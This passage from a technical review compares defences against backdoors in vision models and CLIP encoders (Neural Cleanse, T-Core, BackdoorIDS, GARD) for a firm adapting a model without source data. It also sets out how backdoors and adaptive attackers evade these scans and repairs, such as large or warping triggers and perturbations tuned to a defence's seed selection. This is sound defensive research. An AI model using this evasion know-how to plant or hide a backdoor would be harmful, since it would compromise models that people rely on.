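Their verdict on Neural Cleanse seems too strict for detection. The search uses a class t set by the scan, not the picture's true label. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, the user leaves out pictures that already belong to t. The source model's own predictions could identify those pictures well enough.

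Removing the backdoor depends more on labels. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) describes adding the reconstructed trigger to clean pictures, keeping their true labels and fine-tuning the model on them. If the firm used pseudo-labels instead, about 23% of those from the source model would be wrong, or about 10% after SHOT. The model could still learn to give the same answer with and without the trigger, but some of those answers would be wrong.

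The change of domain may also make the backdoored class stand out less, because a source model is less certain about webcam pictures and clean classes may need smaller masks there. Scanning the model again after adaptation might help.

A scan can also create a substitute for the missing source data. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) describes DeepInspect, which reconstructs training data from the model, but reports that the method seems to detect backdoors less well than Neural Cleanse.

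### Backdoors that reconstruction misses

Neural Cleanse looks for small masks, so it can miss large triggers. On a 224-by-224-pixel image, the BadNets patch that Ahmed and colleagues used has a mask size of 64. Their Blended trigger has a mask value of 0.3 at every pixel, for a total of about 15,000. The scan might still catch such a backdoor if a small part of the trigger is enough to activate it. In one of Wang, Yao and colleagues' face models, the trigger had a size of 3,481, and the scan found a working pattern of size 311.

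Some triggers can't be reproduced by a fixed mask and pattern. WaNet, for example, moves pixels around, so its effect depends on the picture. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues) makes the same point about triggers that change a picture's style.

A scan of the source model before the user trains has little to detect if the backdoor is dormant, as in SCAR's teacher model. Neural Cleanse failed to detect BadBone's backdoors even when they were active.

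### Why a scan cannot find a UAP

Computing a universal adversarial perturbation does not change the source model. A scan uses only the model's weights and the firm's own pictures, so it cannot show whether someone has computed one.

A scan could measure how easily universal patterns fool the model, but all ordinary networks are vulnerable to some degree. *Pick your Poison* (2023) points out that Neural Cleanse optimises the same loss as a UAP attack. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it found patterns that worked almost perfectly for classes with no backdoor. One of the CIFAR-10 patterns looked like an aeroplane, and the model classified it as "airplane". A scan of a clean model can therefore produce a working attack for every class and still correctly report no backdoor, because none of the masks is unusually small.

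*Pick your Poison* proposes a more careful search for backdoors. The user repairs a copy of the model with trusted, labelled pictures, then looks for a pattern that fools the original but not the copy. This should make the scan better at finding backdoors, but it is designed to exclude universal adversarial perturbations (UAPs), which should fool both models. The firm therefore needs adversarial training against UAPs whatever the scan's result.

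### Building outward from trusted parts

*Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where a user has a pretrained encoder (a network that produces features but no class labels) and a labelled dataset. An attacker may have poisoned either or both, and the user has no separate clean set. The paper's method, Trusted Core Bootstrapping (T-Core), looks for a few pictures and channels that are very likely to be clean and builds a model from those, instead of looking for the poisoned ones.

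1. **Choose seed pictures.** Train a classifier on top of the encoder with all the data. In each class, keep the pictures that belong to the largest cluster in every one of several layers. Of these, select the 1% whose nearest neighbours stay most consistent from layer to layer.
2. **Expand the seed.** Train the classifier on the remaining data and, at the same time, on the seed pictures with random wrong labels. This disrupts what the model has learned about clean pictures, so those with the highest loss are probably clean. Add them to the seed until it holds about 20% of the data.
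3. **Find trusted channels.** Damage the model's accuracy by changing only its normalisation layers, then restore accuracy on the clean subset by adjusting a weight for each channel. Trust the 90% of channels that help most.
4. **Train the final model.** Reset the other channels to random values and train them with a new classifier. Gradually add more pictures that seem clean, and stop at 90% of the data.

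The seed selection worked well. In 212 of 225 combinations of dataset, attack and poisoning rate, it picked no poisoned pictures. With only the encoder poisoned, the full method kept the attack success rate (ASR) below 7% in all 17 tests. These are the results, in per cent, for one attack, BadEncoder, on an encoder trained on CIFAR-10:

| User's dataset | Training pictures | Accuracy: no defence → T-Core | ASR: no defence → T-Core |
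|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 73,257 | 65.4 → 85.9 | 97.6 → 3.8 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 39,200 | 80.8 → 90.9 | 99.6 → 3.9 |
| STL-10 (everyday objects) | 5,000 | 76.6 → 55.2 | 98.5 → 4.3 |

Accuracy rises on the two large datasets because T-Core retrains part of the encoder, while the undefended user trains only the classifier. On STL-10, accuracy falls by 21 points, which Zhang, Zhou and colleagues attribute to the small number of pictures. The firm's case would be even harder because it has about 26 pictures per class, and 1% of that is less than one picture.

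T-Core was also tested against an attacker who knows how it chooses its seed and has access to both the encoder and the dataset. The attacker computes a universal adversarial perturbation that makes images resemble the target class's seed images in several layers, then uses it as the trigger for poisoning the dataset.

| Largest change per pixel value | ASR without defence | ASR with T-Core | Poisoned pictures in the seed |
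|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83.7 | 5.7 | 0 |
| 8 | 96.1 | 13.4 | 1 |
| 12 | 96.5 | 21.5 | 4 |
| 16 | 96.8 | 92.5 | 38 |

The defence works fairly well up to 12, but its performance drops sharply beyond that. This test used only a poisoned dataset, so it gives little evidence of how well the defence would work against a malicious provider who knows the method.

T-Core works without source data or a clean set, but it needs labels, so it can't be applied directly to source-free adaptation. It can handle some wrong labels, so pseudo-labels from SHOT are a plausible substitute. However, T-Core assumes that most images with a given label are clean examples of that class, which may not hold if the model producing the pseudo-labels regularly confuses two classes.

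### Flagging triggered pictures during use

A user can also check each picture the model receives instead of the model itself. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this by covering more and more of the picture. While a trigger is active, it dominates the encoder's features, so covering other parts changes little. Once enough of the trigger is covered, the features suddenly change to those of the real object. The features of a clean picture change more smoothly.

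The method divides a picture into 256 squares and masks them one by one in random order until three-quarters of the picture is covered. It runs the encoder on each version and measures the average distance between the first five sets of features. It multiplies this distance by a factor s to get a radius, then groups all the versions with DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins points within that radius of each other. If there is more than one group, the method flags the picture.

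For example, if s is 50 and the first five versions of a triggered picture are 0.001 apart on average, the radius is 0.05, so a later jump of 0.3 splits the versions into two groups. If the first five versions of a clean picture are 0.01 apart on average, the radius is 0.5, and the same jump would not split them.

The table shows results in per cent for four attacks, one of which was tested on two encoders. Accuracy counts every flagged clean image as an error. The last row uses a captioning score instead of accuracy.

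| Attack | Triggered pictures flagged | Clean pictures flagged | ASR: before → after | Accuracy: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 95.8 | 17.4 | 99.5 → 4.5 | 79.1 → 65.7 |
| Drupe | 82.8 | 19.2 | 83.1 → 7.6 | 75.0 → 56.0 |
| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | 93.1 | 28.4 | 99.6 → 6.9 | 57.5 → 42.5 |
| BadCLIP, vision transformer | 95.8 | 25.8 | 100.0 → 4.1 | 61.4 → 46.9 |
| BadVision | 97.0 | 23.8 | 99.0 → 3.0 | 85.3 → 68.7 |

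The main drawback is false alarms. In these tests, 5% of the pictures had a trigger, so only about 15% to 22% of the flagged pictures had one. Using larger squares, 64 instead of 256, reduced the share of clean pictures flagged in the fourth row from 25.8% to 6.7%, but it also reduced detection from 95.8% to 86.4%. Heavy JPEG compression is another weakness, as detection failed for the same encoder once the quality setting fell below 40.

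BackdoorIDS needs no labels, clean data or source data, so it is the only one of the three newer methods that the firm could use unchanged. The firm would still have to choose s. Huang, Li and colleagues use 5 for small networks trained from scratch and 50 for large pretrained models, and a source model that starts from ImageNet weights falls between the two. If the firm trusts its own pictures, it could raise s until the method flags few of them.

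The method cannot detect a trigger in target pictures if the source model doesn't yet respond to it, as in Sheng and colleagues' attack on unlabelled data. The firm would then have to run the check after adaptation. The method might also flag some UAPs, since they too can dominate a picture's features, but Huang, Li and colleagues did not test this.

### Repairing the model without finding the trigger

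*GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) repairs backdoored CLIP models. Some earlier repair methods first try to identify the backdoor's target class, and they can fail badly if they choose the wrong one. One such method, InverTune, uses a small patch to find the target. When Wang, Cai and colleagues replaced a backdoor's patch trigger with a pattern over the whole picture, InverTune chose "screen" instead of "banana" and left an attack success rate of 72.6%. Given the correct class, it lowered the rate to 3.5%.

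GARD avoids this step. For each clean picture x, it computes two altered versions that move the encoder's features as far as possible from the original's. One version, x_g, changes every pixel value by at most 8. The other, x_p, has a 32×32 patch in the centre. GARD then trains the model to bring both sets of features back:

L = L_CLIP + 0.8 [1 − cos(f(x_g), f(x))] + 0.8 [1 − cos(f(x_p), f(x))]

L_CLIP keeps pictures matched to their text, and cos is cosine similarity. The clean features f(x) stay fixed during each update because a backdoored model normally handles clean pictures correctly.

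GARD reduced the ASR to below 1% for all six attacks on both encoders. Clean accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points on the vision transformer and 6.2 points on the ResNet-50. Both altered versions were necessary. The ASR of BadCLIP, which uses a patch, was 99.8% without the patch version, and that of BadVision, which changes the whole picture, was 36.6% without the other version. Ordinary adversarial training on the same data left the ResNet-50 with an ASR of 54.0% for BadNets and 76.6% for BadCLIP, which is further evidence that resistance to small changes does not remove a patch backdoor.

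Wang, Cai and colleagues also tested two attackers who know the defence in detail:

- The first attacker simulates the repair. Every five training steps, the attacker applies two GARD updates to a copy of the model and adjusts the original so that the trigger still works on the copy.
- The second attacker trains the model so that GARD's altered pictures barely move its features, which leaves the defence little to correct.

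The repair reduced the ASR from 97.0–99.8% to at most 0.8% for both attackers, whether they started from BadCLIP or BadVision. This is encouraging, but the first attacker simulated only two updates, while the full repair makes about 3,100. The triggers were also all patches or faint patterns, the two forms that GARD trains against. A further test with a warp like WaNet's would be useful.

GARD needs no source data, but it uses 20,000 clean, labelled pictures, and its protection depends heavily on how many there are:

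| Clean pictures | ASR, BadCLIP | ASR, BadVision |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.6 | 87.6 |
| 5,000 | 3.8 | 61.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 15.9 |
| 20,000 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Smaller sets also mean fewer updates if the number of epochs stays the same, so longer training might recover some of the loss.

The firm has 800 unlabelled pictures, so it cannot use GARD as it stands. Only GARD's L_CLIP term needs labels, so a user could try adding the other two terms to SHOT's loss. As with distillation, the pictures would have to be free of the trigger, because triggered ones would get the attacker's class as their pseudo-label. Adding one triggered picture with the attacker's label to the 20,000 raised BadCLIP's ASR after the repair from 0.8% to 19.0%, and adding two raised it to 68.7%. Clean accuracy barely changed in either case.
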